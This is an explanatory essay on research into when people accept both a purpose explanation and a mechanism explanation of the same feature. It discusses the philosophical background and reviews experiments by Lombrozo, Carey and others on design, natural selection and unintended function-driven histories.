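# When people accept both a purpose explanation and a mechanism explanation of the same thing

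## What are purpose and mechanism explanations, and what shows that people find them compatible?

An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed between its power source and its buzzer. It also beeps to wake its owner. The first is a mechanism explanation, which cites the parts or causal process that produce the thing explained. The second is a purpose explanation, which cites a function, goal or purpose. Psychologists and philosophers usually call the first kind "mechanistic" and the second "functional" or "teleological". Researchers have run experiments with children and adults to study which kind people prefer and, less often, when people accept both.

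Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, compare the clock with two other cases. A fawn has white spots because of its genes and its environment before birth, and also to hide it from predators on sun-flecked ground. A professor gives a pop quiz because she noticed that students were coming to class unprepared, and also to test and improve their grasp of the material. The purposes have different sources. Somebody designed the clock to wake people, and the professor has her own goal, but the fawn's spots can serve a purpose that nobody intended.

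"Mechanism" is ambiguous too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes explanations of how something came about, which philosophers call etiological, from explanations of how it works now, which they call constitutive. Plainer terms are origin mechanism and working mechanism. The clock's origin mechanism is the process that produced it in the factory, and its working mechanism is the circuit. The two are easy to confuse because either can answer a "why" question.

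### Where the distinction comes from

Aristotle held that a why-question can have four kinds of answer. Two of them correspond to mechanism and purpose explanations: the efficient cause, which brings a thing about, and the final cause, which is the purpose it exists for. In *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, Lombrozo (2010) gives the example of a piano, whose efficient cause is its manufacture and whose final cause is making music. Aristotle meant purposes to add to the other kinds of answer, not replace them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he thought that someone who knows what a kidney is made of must also know that it filters blood in order to understand it.

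He also applied final causes much more widely than most people now would, holding that rocks fell to reach their natural place. After the scientific revolution such purposes looked obscure, and many scientists thought Darwin's theory had made them obsolete, yet biologists went on saying what organs are for. Around the middle of the twentieth century, the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to show that this talk is harmless. On his analysis, "The heart has the function of pumping blood" means only that organisms with a circulation pump blood only if they have a heart, which mentions no purpose. Critics replied that artificial hearts pump blood too, so the natural one isn't strictly necessary.

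Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, shifted attention to the person doing the explaining, using the example of a chess-playing computer. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that each part will do its job, and ignores what the parts are made of. For example, a person can predict from the design stance that a typewriter bell will ring near the margin, provided that the typewriter works. Dennett added an intentional stance, which treats the computer as a rational player with information and goals. This may be the only practical stance for an opponent trying to win, although a person can normally predict a breakdown only from the physical stance.

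Frank Keil brought a similar idea into psychology. He argued that even young children have several "modes of construal", including a physical one and a teleological, or purpose-based, one. A mode of construal frames an explanation but does not supply the knowledge needed to complete it. For example, a child who wonders what a fawn's spots are for still needs some idea of predators to find an answer.

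Lombrozo maps mechanism explanations onto Dennett's physical stance and purpose explanations onto his design stance, but the fit is loose. Explaining a professor's quiz by her goals is closer to the intentional stance, and philosophers disagree about whether the design stance assumes a designer. This matters for whether people accept both explanations, because someone who accepts a purpose explanation of a clock may be thinking of the clock's function or of what an engineer wanted.

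### Can both be true, and do people treat them as rivals?

Purpose explanations are usually read as shorthand for earlier causes, because the effects they name come after the things they explain. The owner wakes up after the clock beeps, and the students learn their lesson after the quiz. But before the professor set the quiz, she wanted her students to learn and believed that a quiz would help. Similarly, spots hid fawns in earlier generations, which helped spots to spread and persist. The philosopher Larry Wright's general version is that the trait is there because it has the effect that the explanation names. On this reading, the fawn's genes and its camouflage belong to one causal history, so the mechanism and purpose explanations can both be true.

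A purpose explanation also leaves the mechanism largely open. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld illustrate this with a passage from William James. Iron filings move straight at a magnet and, if something blocks them, stay pressed against the obstacle. Romeo, facing a wall, climbs over it to reach Juliet. Because only his goal is fixed, "he went that way to reach Juliet" is true whichever route he took. Likewise, the clock beeps to wake its owner whether it runs on electronics or compressed air. Dennett made the same point about his stances, saying that one person can be a computer's opponent, redesigner and repairman at different times without inconsistency.

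A particular mechanism explanation can rule out a purpose, although mechanism explanations in general don't. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, contrast a teapot's handle, which has a purpose, with an accidental scratch on its spout, which doesn't. If the spout was scratched when somebody dropped the pot, that mechanism is evidence against any claim that the scratch is there for decoration.

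Whether people treat the two explanations as rivals is a separate, psychological question. A person might grant that both explanations of the fawn's spots could be true, and still believe less in the camouflage after hearing about the genes. Psychologists call that drop in belief discounting. A person might also make the opposite mistake and accept two explanations that cannot both be true. The title of Keil's chapter in *Conjunctive Explanations*, a volume that Schupbach and Glass introduce, includes the phrase "Conjunction, Coexistence, Competition, and Cooperation", which is a fair list of the options.

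### What each type of study can show

Much of the early evidence came from experiments that made people choose between the two kinds of explanation. In one of Keil's experiments, kindergarten and second-grade children heard that two people disagreed about why plants are green, and had to pick the better reason. One person said that being green is better for plants and helps there be more of them; the other said that tiny parts in the plants mix together to give the colour. Other children chose between the same two reasons for an emerald. Second graders preferred the purpose explanation for plants and the mechanism explanation for emeralds.

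*Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* points out that the tiny-parts answer is roughly correct in both cases. Plants contain chloroplasts full of chlorophyll, and emeralds contain traces of chromium and vanadium. A child who picked the purpose answer for plants therefore passed over a true answer, but didn't necessarily think it was false. The forced choice measured only which answer children preferred, so a child who believed both but liked the purpose answer better wouldLook the same in the results as a child who rejected the tiny-parts answer.

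Deborah Kelemen, another developmental psychologist, objected to Keil's wording because "helps there be more" suits living things but hardly suits stones. She asked children whether a rock was pointy because bits of stuff had piled up on it or because being pointy keeps animals from sitting on it, and they chose the purpose even for the rock. Keil and Kelemen disagree about what children prefer, but her task, like his, made people choose between two answers, so it couldn't show whether they would also have accepted the other one. Lombrozo and Carey therefore overstate her result when they write that adults "accepted" purpose explanations only for artifacts and biological parts.

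An open question lets people give both explanations instead of choosing one. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe an experiment that Lombrozo ran with Nicholas Gwynne, in which participants read about a plant called a narp. A gene, XP2, causes its speckled pattern, and the pattern attracts butterflies that help with pollination. Participants then explained in a sentence why narps are speckled, and could mention the gene, the butterflies or both. An answer that mentions both shows that the participant combined the two explanations, but one that mentions only the butterflies doesn't show that the participant rejected the gene, since they may just have stopped writing.

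The explanations people wrote were related to how they reasoned afterwards. For instance, they learned that the narp's speckles were high in contrast, then judged whether the same would be true of another plant with the gene or another plant that attracts butterflies. Participants who had given a purpose explanation were more likely than the others to extend such properties to things that shared the function. For living things, they were also less likely to extend them to things that shared the underlying cause. The two kinds of explanation therefore differ in how people use them as well as in wording, but that doesn't mean they conflict.

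Lombrozo and Carey tested whether people accept both explanations by asking 36 Harvard undergraduates to judge each one separately. In one story, Sally owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in caves. The best caves are big enough to echo, so she enlarges them all to make the echoes louder. Participants were asked why Sally's caves are large and circled yes or no for each of five answers, including "because larger caves produce audible echoes" (the purpose answer) and "because Sally enlarged them" (the mechanism answer). A yes meant that the answer was true of the story and addressed the question. Participants were told that they could say yes to more than one answer.

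For stories like this one, in which somebody intended the function, 86% of the 36 participants accepted the purpose answer and 100% accepted the mechanism answer. Since everyone accepted the mechanism, the 31 people who accepted the purpose accepted both. Group percentages usually give only a range for this overlap. If a share *p* of participants accepts the purpose and a share *m* accepts the mechanism, the share accepting both is at least *p* + *m* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and *m*. With 70% and 60%, the overlap could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and we would need the individual answers to find the exact figure.

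Only 11% of these students accepted a true but irrelevant answer about tourists going sightseeing, and none accepted a false one, so they were not simply agreeing with everything. This is good evidence that people can accept both explanations together. But the case was an easy one, because the mechanism answer named the person whose plan supplied the purpose and took only three words to say how the thing came to exist. The students might have responded differently to a detailed account of how it works.

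Participants also rated how satisfying they found each answer they had accepted, from 1 to 7. The two kinds of explanation could compete on satisfaction even when people accept both, and the ratings show a faint sign of this. The mechanism answer averaged 5.28 in stories where the feature had an intended function and 6.14 in stories where it came about by accident, a trend that fell just short of statistical significance. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that the mechanism had "no competition" in the accident stories. That may be right, but in those stories the answer also said that Sally had enlarged the caves *accidentally*, and the extra word alone could have made it a better explanation.

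People who accept both explanations may still be discounting, that is, believing the purpose explanation less because they know the mechanism. Every participant who judged the purpose explanation had already read how the caves came to be large, so we can't tell whether the 86% would have been higher without that information. A test would need to compare people who learn only the function with people who learn both the function and the mechanism, and have both groups judge the same purpose explanation. If the second group believes it less, learning the mechanism has weakened that belief. Ideally, the first group would also read extra text as long as the description of the mechanism, so that text length couldn't explain the difference.

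Lombrozo's 2010 work includes a comparison of this form, but it varied the function. Participants read about shrimp that eat three foods, A, B and C. Food A makes the shrimp reflect ultraviolet light unless B prevents it, and C stops B from doing so. The reflection therefore depends on C, although C doesn't produce it directly. Half the participants also read that reflecting the light regulates the shrimp's temperature, and that shrimp evolved to eat A and C for this reason. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld report that these participants were more inclined to call C a cause. This design isolates how learning a function affects causal judgements. Testing how learning a mechanism affects belief in a purpose requires holding the function constant and adding the mechanism.

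### Three proposed conditions

Researchers have proposed three conditions under which people accept a purpose explanation alongside a mechanism explanation. The first is that the function helped cause the trait, through selection or design. The second is that people readily think of a designer who intended the trait to serve that function. The third is that people hear the why-question as asking what the trait is for.

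An alarm clock is a poor test of these conditions because somebody designed it, it beeps because of what beeping does, and a person who asks why it beeps may mean "what for?". To tell the conditions apart, we need more unusual cases, in which a feature spreads because of an effect that nobody noticed.

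## Must the function have helped cause the trait?

The idea that a function must have helped cause the trait comes from philosophers who were puzzled that purpose explanations seem to explain the present by the future. The puzzle is clearest when the effect never happens. If someone runs to catch a bus and misses it, catching the bus can't have caused the running, yet "to catch the bus" is still a good explanation of it. Philosophers have proposed several solutions, and each suggests a different prediction about which purpose explanations people will accept.

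### How an effect can explain its own cause

Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) gave what became a standard answer for human action. On this view, an explanation by motives is an ordinary causal explanation in which some of the earlier conditions are states of mind. A desire to catch the bus and a belief that running is the way to do it explain the run, and the runner had both before setting off. One of their own examples was a fall in cotton prices in 1946, which newspapers traced to a New Orleans speculator who feared that he held too much cotton and began to sell. His fear came before the sale, even though his aim lay in the future.

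A butterfly has no plans for its colouring, so plans can't explain why the colouring is there. Hempel and Oppenheim denied that biological purposes explain why a trait is present. They held that a sound explanation must let us deduce the thing explained. We can't deduce that butterflies have a certain colouring from the fact that it hides them from birds, just as we can't deduce that there is a sports car in the drive from the fact that one would impress the neighbours. They suspected that purpose explanations in biology appeal to us because we know purposes from our own behaviour, and that we mistake this familiarity for understanding.

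Larry Wright wanted to keep the butterfly's purpose and still have a causal explanation. As Lombrozo and Carey set out his analysis, an effect F can explain a feature X if and only if two things are true:

1. F is a consequence of X.
2. X is there because it results in F.

Eyes meet both clauses. Seeing is a consequence of having eyes, and eyes spread and persisted because ancestors that could see fared better than those that couldn't. The heart shows why the second clause is needed. Pumping blood and making a thumping sound are both consequences of having a heart, but only pumping helps explain why animals have hearts.

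Wright calls such a history a consequence etiology, meaning that the process is sensitive to the consequences of what it produces. Natural selection and deliberate action qualify, as does the kind of learning in which a rat presses a lever because earlier presses brought food. Lombrozo and Carey use the narrower term "design etiology" for a consequence etiology in which somebody intended the feature to have the effect. An alarm clock's beep has a design etiology, while a fawn's spots have only a consequence etiology.

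Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's 1973 article with reorienting the debate. He regards much of the later literature as refining Wright's idea, including work by philosophers who resist that description.

### A function without a history

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, thought that philosophers were wrong about what functions explain. When we call the heart a pump, he argued, we are explaining how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body. Similarly, we explain how an assembly line makes its product by describing what each worker does. A worker's function is whatever that description mentions, regardless of how the worker got the job. Such accounts are "ahistorical" because they define a function by what a part contributes now.

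Cummins's best example is a sundial. A visitor points to the upright part and asks why it is there, and a companion replies that it casts a shadow, which tells the time. That is a good answer if somebody put it there for that reason. But suppose instead that an ancient building collapsed, a large piece of stone happened to lodge in a mosaic of the zodiac, and the local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. Telling the time is arguably the stone's function now, but the stone is not there because it casts a shadow. Cummins concluded that a function can explain a thing's presence only when it was someone's reason for putting the thing there.

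Wright's analysis has the same result for the fallen stone, which fails his second clause. The disagreement is over natural selection. Cummins discusses the contractile vacuole, a structure that expels excess water from single-celled organisms called protozoans. A protozoan's inherited genetic plan determines whether it has one, and mutations alter that plan regardless of whether the result is useful. Marine species also have the vacuole, although they have no excess water to expel. Cummins writes that "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". Selection might then explain why protozoans of a certain sort still exist, but not why those protozoans have vacuoles.

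This seems right about an individual organism but less convincing about a species. Someone who asks why fawns have spots may want to know why nearly all fawns have them when only a few once did. Differences in survival explain that change, even though any one fawn has spots because of its genes.

Cummins also objected that Wright's second clause leaves "because" unexplained. If there is a sense of "because" in which we have hearts because they pump and not because they thump, Wright needs to explain that sense. Otherwise he has replaced one unexplained word, "function", with another. This is a serious problem for a philosophical definition, but much less of one for a psychologist, who can find out when people accept the "because" without analysing it first.

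### Three histories for the same caves

Lombrozo and Carey did this with the stories about Sally's canyon park. They asked which purpose explanations people accept, not which are legitimate, but the philosophical positions translate fairly directly into predictions. If people require a prior intention, they should accept the purpose explanation only when somebody had the purpose in mind. If they apply Wright's condition, they should also accept it when the effect helped cause the trait without anyone noticing. If they take "because larger caves produce audible echoes" to describe what the size now does for the park, roughly as an ahistorical account would, they should accept it whatever the history.

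Psychologists had mostly discussed a different factor, domain, meaning whether the thing is an artifact, part of an organism, or something like a rock. The anthropologist Scott Atran proposed that purpose explanations belong to an innate module for reasoning about living things and only later extend to artifacts. Domain and history usually go together, since people design artifacts and selection shapes organisms. In the earlier forced-choice experiments, participants knew what kind of thing they were judging, but nobody told them how it got its features. They may have inferred a likely history from the kind of thing it was and judged the explanation by that history.

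To separate the two factors, Lombrozo and Carey gave participants the history. The story in which Sally wants louder echoes belongs to their first experiment, which combined three domains with three histories. These are the histories for the caves:

- Design: Sally enlarges the caves to make the echoes louder.
- Unintended but function-driven: tourists prefer the large caves because of the echoes. Sally doesn't realise this, but she notices that larger caves are everyone's favourites and decides to enlarge them all.
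- Accident: Sally enlarges the caves by mistake while reinforcing them to make them safer. The tourists love the result because large caves echo.

Lombrozo and Carey call the middle type "NICE", for "non-intentional consequence etiology". They wrote matching stories about larger satellite dishes, which are more sensitive, and cats with larger ears, which hear mice better. Other sets involved a change of colour (hats, dogs' noses and dirt paths that glow in the dark) or shape (sharpened spades and pointed gopher claws that damage weed roots, and pointed rocks that keep birds off). Each participant read three stories, which covered all three histories, domains and kinds of change, so nobody judged the same example twice.

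The function-driven story is important because it separates having a causal role from being intended. If large caves had not echoed, the tourists would not have preferred them and Sally would have left the caves alone. In one respect this is a purer case of Wright's condition than ordinary design is. Cummins points out that in design, the designer's belief about what a thing will do is the cause, rather than the thing's actually doing it. In the design story about hats, Carl dyes them to glow because he expects drivers to notice them, and he would have dyed them even if he had been wrong. Sally has no such belief about echoes, so only the real echoes, through their effect on the tourists, can have led her to change the caves. Someone who applied only Wright's condition should accept the purpose explanation here at least as readily as in the design stories.

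The results were as follows, with satisfaction on the same 1-to-7 scale as before.

| | Design | Unintended, function-driven | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the purpose explanation | 86% | 50% | 17% |
| Accepted the mechanism explanation | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Accepted "that's the way Sally wanted them" (or Fred, or Carl) | 89% | 92% | 17% |
| Least possible share accepting both purpose and mechanism (arithmetic) | 86% | 42% | 14% |
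| Mean satisfaction with the purpose explanation | 5.77 | 4.17 | 3.83 |
| Mean satisfaction with the mechanism explanation | 5.28 | 5.27 | 6.14 |

History strongly affected whether people accepted the purpose explanation, and all three percentages differed significantly from one another. The people who accepted it also found it more satisfying in the design stories than in the function-driven ones. (The 3.83 for accidents is an average of only six ratings.) Domain had no significant effect on acceptance or satisfaction. Participants almost never accepted a purpose explanation for the accidental features of hats and tools, even though people normally explain such artifacts by their purposes. Being part of an artifact is therefore not enough to make people accept a purpose explanation for a feature.

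Domain may still make a difference. The experiment had only 12 judgements for each combination of domain and history, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Every story also has a person altering the cave, the cat or the dirt, so participants may have thought of all these things as artifacts. Lombrozo and Carey raise this objection and reply that people often rejected the purpose explanation even for obvious artifacts. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how people would judge a cave that water had carved.

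The low figure for accidents counts against the ahistorical reading. The caves in that story echo, and the echoes please the tourists, but most participants didn't accept this as a reason why the caves are large. Six of the 36 participants did accept a purpose explanation for an accident, so the claim in Lombrozo and Carey's abstract that people accepted such explanations "only" when the function had played a causal role is slightly too strong. Some of the six may have been careless, since three people accepted the true but irrelevant answer in the same stories. Their answers may also reflect a real tendency, since adults accept more unwarranted purpose explanations when they have to answer quickly.

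The fall from 50% to 17% is harder to interpret because the stories also differ in what Sally wanted. She wanted large caves in the design and function-driven stories but not in the accident story, and participants' answers to "that's the way Sally wanted them" show that they noticed this. Perhaps they required only that somebody made the change on purpose, not that the echoes helped cause it. A better comparison would be a story in which Sally deliberately enlarges the caves for an unrelated reason, such as fitting in more picnic tables, and the echoes turn out to be popular. If people rejected the echoes as an explanation there too, we could be more confident that the causal role was what mattered. Lombrozo and Carey did not include such a story, but they later found high acceptance for naturally selected traits, which nobody chose, and this makes the worry less pressing.

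### How many people accepted both?

Lombrozo and Carey report acceptance separately for each explanation, so the joint figures in the table are calculated minimums. In the function-driven stories, 18 of the 36 people accepted the purpose explanation and 33 accepted the mechanism explanation, so at least 15 (42%) accepted both. In the accident stories, six accepted the purpose explanation and 35 accepted the mechanism explanation, so at least five (14%) accepted both. The true figures are at most 50% and 17%, the shares who accepted the purpose explanation.

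People who accepted the purpose explanation rarely rejected the mechanism explanation. At least 15 of the 18 who accepted a purpose in a function-driven story also accepted the mechanism, as did at least five of the six who accepted a purpose for an accident. Joint acceptance fell from 86% to 14% because fewer people accepted the purpose.

This is good evidence for coexistence, but it doesn't rule out competition, because no group judged the purpose answer without knowing the mechanism. Still, the mere presence of a mechanism answer doesn't explain the differences between the histories, since it was present in all three.

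The satisfaction ratings also hint that the two explanations don't compete strongly. If they did, we would expect the mechanism explanation to be more satisfying when the purpose explanation was less so. The purpose explanation was much less satisfying in the function-driven stories than in the design stories (4.17 against 5.77), but the mechanism explanation's average was almost the same in both (5.28 and 5.27). It rose only in the accident stories, and that marginal rise may be due to the extra word "accidentally". The comparison is rough, because different people accepted and rated the two answers.

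The exact percentages also may not hold for people in general. With 36 participants, a true rate anywhere from about a third to two thirds could easily produce a result of 50%. All the participants were students at one highly selective university, who are probably more practised than most people at accepting several answers to one question.

### Did people miss the causal role?

Half of the participants rejected the purpose explanation in stories that meet Wright's condition. They may have lost track of the story. Sally's unwitting response to the tourists' taste for echoes takes several steps to follow, and a participant who missed one might think the echoes had nothing to do with the size of the caves. If so, people could be applying Wright's condition but getting the facts wrong.

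Lombrozo and Carey tested this in a second experiment with 32 students. Each student read two function-driven stories, one about Carl's glow-in-the-dark hats and the other about Fred, a genetic engineer who sells weed-eating gophers. Fred's clients tend to buy gophers with pointed claws because the claws damage weed roots. Fred doesn't know why these gophers are popular, but he sees that they are and gives all his gophers pointed claws. Participants judged the usual answers to "Why do Fred's gophers have pointy claws?" They then judged whether some counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if things had been different) were true or false. The most important one was that if pointy claws didn't damage weed roots, Fred probably wouldn't have decided to give them to all his gophers.

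Participants judged this kind of counterfactual true 81% of the time, but accepted the purpose explanation only 53% of the time. They had no difficulty with counterfactuals in general, since everyone who saw one about the mechanism (if Fred hadn't modified the gophers, they probably wouldn't all have pointy claws) judged it true, and everyone who saw one based on a false answer rejected it. So most people evidently understood that the function made a difference.

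Understanding that the effect had made the difference did little to make participants accept the purpose explanation. They judged the counterfactual true in about 90% of the cases where they accepted the explanation, and in about 70% of the cases where they rejected it. The gap is in the direction that Wright's analysis predicts, but it was not statistically significant, and the counterfactual answers accounted for less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. These figures imply that in about a third of all cases, a participant agreed that the effect had made the difference but still rejected it as an answer to "why?".

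The order of the stories provided a second check. By the time participants reached their second story, they had already considered a counterfactual that made the function's causal role apparent. If they had merely overlooked that role the first time, more of them should have accepted the purpose explanation the second time. Acceptance was about the same, at 56% for the first story and 50% for the second. However, the reminder was fairly subtle and concerned a different story, so participants could have overlooked the role again.

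Lombrozo and Carey conclude that a causal role may be necessary for people to accept a purpose explanation but isn't sufficient. The evidence that it isn't sufficient is much stronger. To support the claim that it is necessary, they point out that only three of the 32 participants accepted the purpose explanation while judging its counterfactual false. But people judged that counterfactual true most of the time, so there would have been few such cases even if the two judgements were unrelated. The main evidence for necessity is the accident stories, which are complicated by the fact that nobody in them wanted the change.

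One reason for the split may be that participants who agreed about what happened understood the word "because" differently. The answer "because the pointy claws damage weed roots" has no phrase like "in order to" that clearly expresses a purpose. Some participants may have read it as a plain causal claim, which is true of Fred's gophers. Others may have read it as saying that Fred had damaging roots in mind, which is false.

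Of the 32 participants, 28 gave the same verdict on the purpose explanation in both stories. Random guessing would have produced matching verdicts only about half the time, so guessing does not explain the split. The 50% in the first experiment therefore probably reflects two groups of people with different standards rather than general uncertainty about strange stories.

The people who said no must have wanted something beyond a causal role that was present in the design stories. It may have been a designer who intended the effect, or it may have been familiarity. People make things for a purpose every day, but it is unusual for a breeder to copy a popular feature without knowing why it is popular. Lombrozo and Carey's remaining three experiments tested these two possibilities against each other.

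## Is a designer needed, or is selection enough?

Two accounts could explain why acceptance of the purpose explanation fell from 86% when the maker intended the effect to 50% when the maker didn't notice it. One, which we can call the designer account, is that some people accept a purpose explanation only if they think somebody had the purpose in mind. The other, the pattern account, is that people want a process they recognise and could expect to see again.

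Lombrozo and Carey use "generality" to mean how closely the process by which a function caused a trait fits a familiar, predictable pattern. The cave stories can't be used to separate the effect of a designer from that of a familiar pattern, because the design version has both and the unintended version has neither. For their third experiment, they chose natural selection, a process that most students have learned about but that nobody directs.

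### Breeding and natural selection

Each of the 36 participants, all students at selective universities, read one story. Some read about the purple-frocked lemur, a small primate that hunts bugs at night. In the breeding version, anthropologists visiting Madagascar worry that the lemurs will die out because they are bad at catching bugs in dim light, so the anthropologists breed the ones with the largest, most sensitive eyes. In the natural selection version, the anthropologists only study the lemurs and find that those with bigger eyes caught more bugs, lived longer and had more offspring. Both versions end with large-eyed lemurs and the question of why today's lemurs have large eyes. Other participants read matching stories about a dark blue fish that is hard to see or a bird whose sharp beak is good for pecking at worms.

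If people need a designer, they should accept the purpose explanation ("because large eyes are better for catching bugs") more often for breeding than for natural selection. If a familiar pattern is enough, they should accept it often in both cases. Of the 18 people who read about breeding, 14 accepted it (78%), as did 17 of the 18 who read about natural selection (94%). The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one the designer account predicts. *Teleological Explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2003) summarises an earlier, smaller version in which 100% accepted it for breeding and 83% for natural selection. The reversal suggests that neither difference means much. Large majorities accepted the purpose explanation for both processes in both versions.

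The questionnaire also offered two answers about intentions. Everyone who read about breeding accepted "because that's the way the anthropologists wanted them", and nobody who read about natural selection did. Nobody in either group thought that the lemurs had wanted large eyes. But the list had no answer about God or Nature, so a participant who vaguely imagined Nature giving the lemurs what they needed would have had no intention answer to circle. The answers therefore show only that participants who read about natural selection didn't see the anthropologists or the lemurs as designers.

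The mechanism answer was "because over several generations purple-frocked lemurs with bigger eyes produced more offspring". Of the people who read about natural selection, 94% accepted this answer, compared with 67% of those who read about breeding. Those who accepted it also found it more satisfying for natural selection (5.06 out of 7) than for breeding (3.58). Lombrozo and Carey suggest that the answer sounded odd for breeding because it leaves out the anthropologists, or that people don't understand how breeding works. The natural selection story also mentioned the extra offspring more explicitly.

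At least 16 of the 18 people who read about natural selection must have accepted both the purpose explanation and the mechanism explanation, about the same share as in the original design stories. For the breeding story, the number was between 8 and 12. A designer didn't help people combine the two explanations here, probably because the mechanism answer left the designer out. In the natural selection story, the two answers also support each other. Lemurs with bigger eyes had more offspring because they caught more bugs, so the purpose answer explains why the mechanism answer is true.

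### Can an odd process become familiar?

Comparing the lemurs' 94% with the caves' 50% is risky, because the stories differ in more than familiarity. Nobody changes the lemurs in the natural selection story, but participants who read the cave story were told that Sally "does not realize" why visitors like the large caves. That remark may have made them think about her intentions. The wording also differs, and "better for catching bugs" sounds more like a purpose than "because larger caves produce audible echoes". Lombrozo and Carey add that students may have heard this sort of explanation of evolved traits before.

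Their fourth experiment avoids these problems by keeping the story and the question the same and changing only what people read first. Half of the 72 participants, all from Harvard's summer community, read one unintended function-driven story, about either Fred's gophers with pointed claws or Carl's dogs with glowing noses. The other half read the same story after two similar ones about the same person. In the gopher set, Fred notices that gophers with a high metabolism sell best and starts making only those, without realising that customers want them because they can eat more weeds before they are full. Then he does the same with large noses, which help gophers tell weeds from other plants by smell. By the time the claws come up, the reader has a good idea of how Fred's business works.

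| | One story | Third of three similar stories |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the purpose explanation | 58% | 81% |
| Accepted the mechanism explanation | 75% | 97% |
| Accepted "that's the way Fred (or Carl) wanted them" | 69% | 83% |
| Accepted a true but irrelevant answer | 11% | 3% |
| Least possible share accepting both purpose and mechanism (arithmetic) | 33% | 78% |

The rise in acceptance of the purpose explanation was statistically significant. The designer account has trouble explaining it because the extra stories add no designer. If anything, they make it clearer that Fred doesn't know what his gophers' features are good for.

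Reading three stories about useful features may have made people think more about usefulness. To check, Lombrozo and Carey gave another 18 people three accident stories, in which the features were also useful but their usefulness hadn't caused them. Three of the 18 accepted the purpose explanation, compared with three of the 12 who had judged the same stories individually in the first experiment. The groups are small and come from different experiments, but the acceptance rate was no higher among people who read three stories.

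Eight more people accepted the purpose explanation after three stories than after one. Eight more also accepted the mechanism explanation, and this increase is harder to explain. Lombrozo and Carey reply that repeating the story made all of its causes look more general, including Fred's genetic engineering. That is reasonable, but reading three stories could produce the same numbers by making people more willing to accept any real cause in them, whether or not they noticed a pattern in which functions drive changes.

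The accident control can't separate these possibilities. Usefulness wasn't a cause in the accident stories, so a greater willingness to accept real causes wouldn't have changed acceptance of the purpose explanation. The mechanism explanation in those stories can't show a general rise either, because 97% of people had accepted it in the first experiment, which left almost no room for an increase.

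The experiment is therefore better evidence against the designer account than for the pattern account. However the extra stories worked, they led four in five people to accept a purpose that the maker didn't have in mind. There is also no sign that people accepted the mechanism explanation less when they accepted the purpose explanation more.

A defender of the designer account could object that some people in the gopher stories do have the purpose in mind. Fred's customers buy gophers with pointed claws *because* the claws damage roots. Only Fred is unaware of this, and three stories about his customers may have drawn attention to what they wanted. This is a fair objection to calling the process unintended, and it also applies to the joggers who buy Carl's bright hats. It doesn't apply to the lemurs, because nobody chose their eyes. A critic would need separate arguments to dismiss the gophers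 and the lemurs, so the two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone.

### Do the people who accept the purpose see a pattern?

If generality matters, it might also explain why people disagree about the same story. Those who accept that Carl's hats glow "because they're attention grabbing at night" may think businesses often work like Carl's, while those who reject this explanation may think his case is a fluke.

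Lombrozo and Carey tested this in their fifth experiment, with 36 Harvard students. Each student judged the explanations for a story with an unintended outcome, then read a second story about the same person. In the second story about a shop owner named Carl, joggers buy introductory yoga books from his shop to learn how to stretch. Carl doesn't know that joggers are buying them, but he sees that the books sell quickly and orders more. Participants rated how plausible this was from 1 to 7.

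The 26 people who had accepted the purpose explanation gave the new story an average rating of 6.23, and the 10 who had rejected it gave 5.50. This difference was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A slightly firmer result is that, among those who accepted the purpose explanation, people who found it more satisfying also tended to find the new story more plausible (a correlation of 0.40). Satisfaction with the mechanism and intention answers had no such link to plausibility, so the result doesn't just reflect people who give high ratings to everything.

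But I doubt generality explains much of the disagreement. The people who rejected the purpose explanation still rated the second story's plausibility at 5.50 out of 7, so they apparently found Carl's way of doing business quite believable. Plausibility is also an imperfect measure of generality, since a person can find a story believable without thinking that such things happen often.

The 58% who accepted the purpose at the start of the fourth experiment was a typical rate. Across these experiments, 83 of the 140 people (59%) who judged a single unintended story, or the first of two, accepted the purpose. The 81% who accepted it after three stories is therefore a real improvement, though probably not a huge one, since 72% of participants in the fifth experiment accepted it after reading only one story.

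### Why a pattern might matter

Lombrozo and Carey suggest why people care whether a process is familiar even after learning what happened. Their hypothesis, "Explanation for Export", is that the function of an explanation is to pick out information that people can use in new cases to predict what will happen or to change it.

Their example is a forest fire. The fire needed both an unattended campfire and oxygen, but people explain it by the campfire. Oxygen is present in every forest, so mentioning it doesn't help anyone predict which forest will burn next. Campfires are present in only some forests, can affect whether a forest burns, and are common enough to be worth remembering.

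The hypothesis implies both conditions that Lombrozo and Carey found. People who want to change something need to know its causes, because changing something that merely accompanies it won't help. An explanation should therefore cite a cause, which rules out the echoes in the accident story. People also need the cause to work in a similar way next time. When Sally wants echoes, anyone who knows that large caves echo has some reason to expect her to enlarge caves. When she doesn't know about the echoes, the same fact is useful only to someone who also knows that visitors choose caves for their echoes and that Sally copies whatever is popular. Someone who has read three stories about Fred has learned this sort of thing about him.

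Lombrozo and Carey connect Explanation for Export to earlier work. The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that explanations should cite causes that made a difference, which he identifies by describing the causal process as generally as possible. The computer scientist Judea Pearl links a good explanation to how well its causal relationships transfer to other situations. Explanation for Export adds a psychological reason for these preferences, which is that such explanations are useful to the people who have them.

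On the pattern account, designers matter because when somebody wants an effect and knows how to get it, we can expect the thing that produces it to appear. Natural selection creates a similarly reliable link between an effect and the existence of the thing that produces it, but without intention. The account therefore allows that designers make purpose explanations more acceptable, and treats design as one familiar pattern among several.

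The hypothesis came after the results, and Lombrozo and Carey call their two conditions "somewhat unparsimonious and post hoc". It also needs an independent measure of generality, because how general a process looks depends on how we describe it. The same events can be described as "a breeder copies a feature without knowing what it does", which sounds unusual, or as "a business makes more of what sells", which sounds ordinary. Without a rule for choosing the description, we could call a process general whenever people accept the purpose explanation and unusual whenever they don't.

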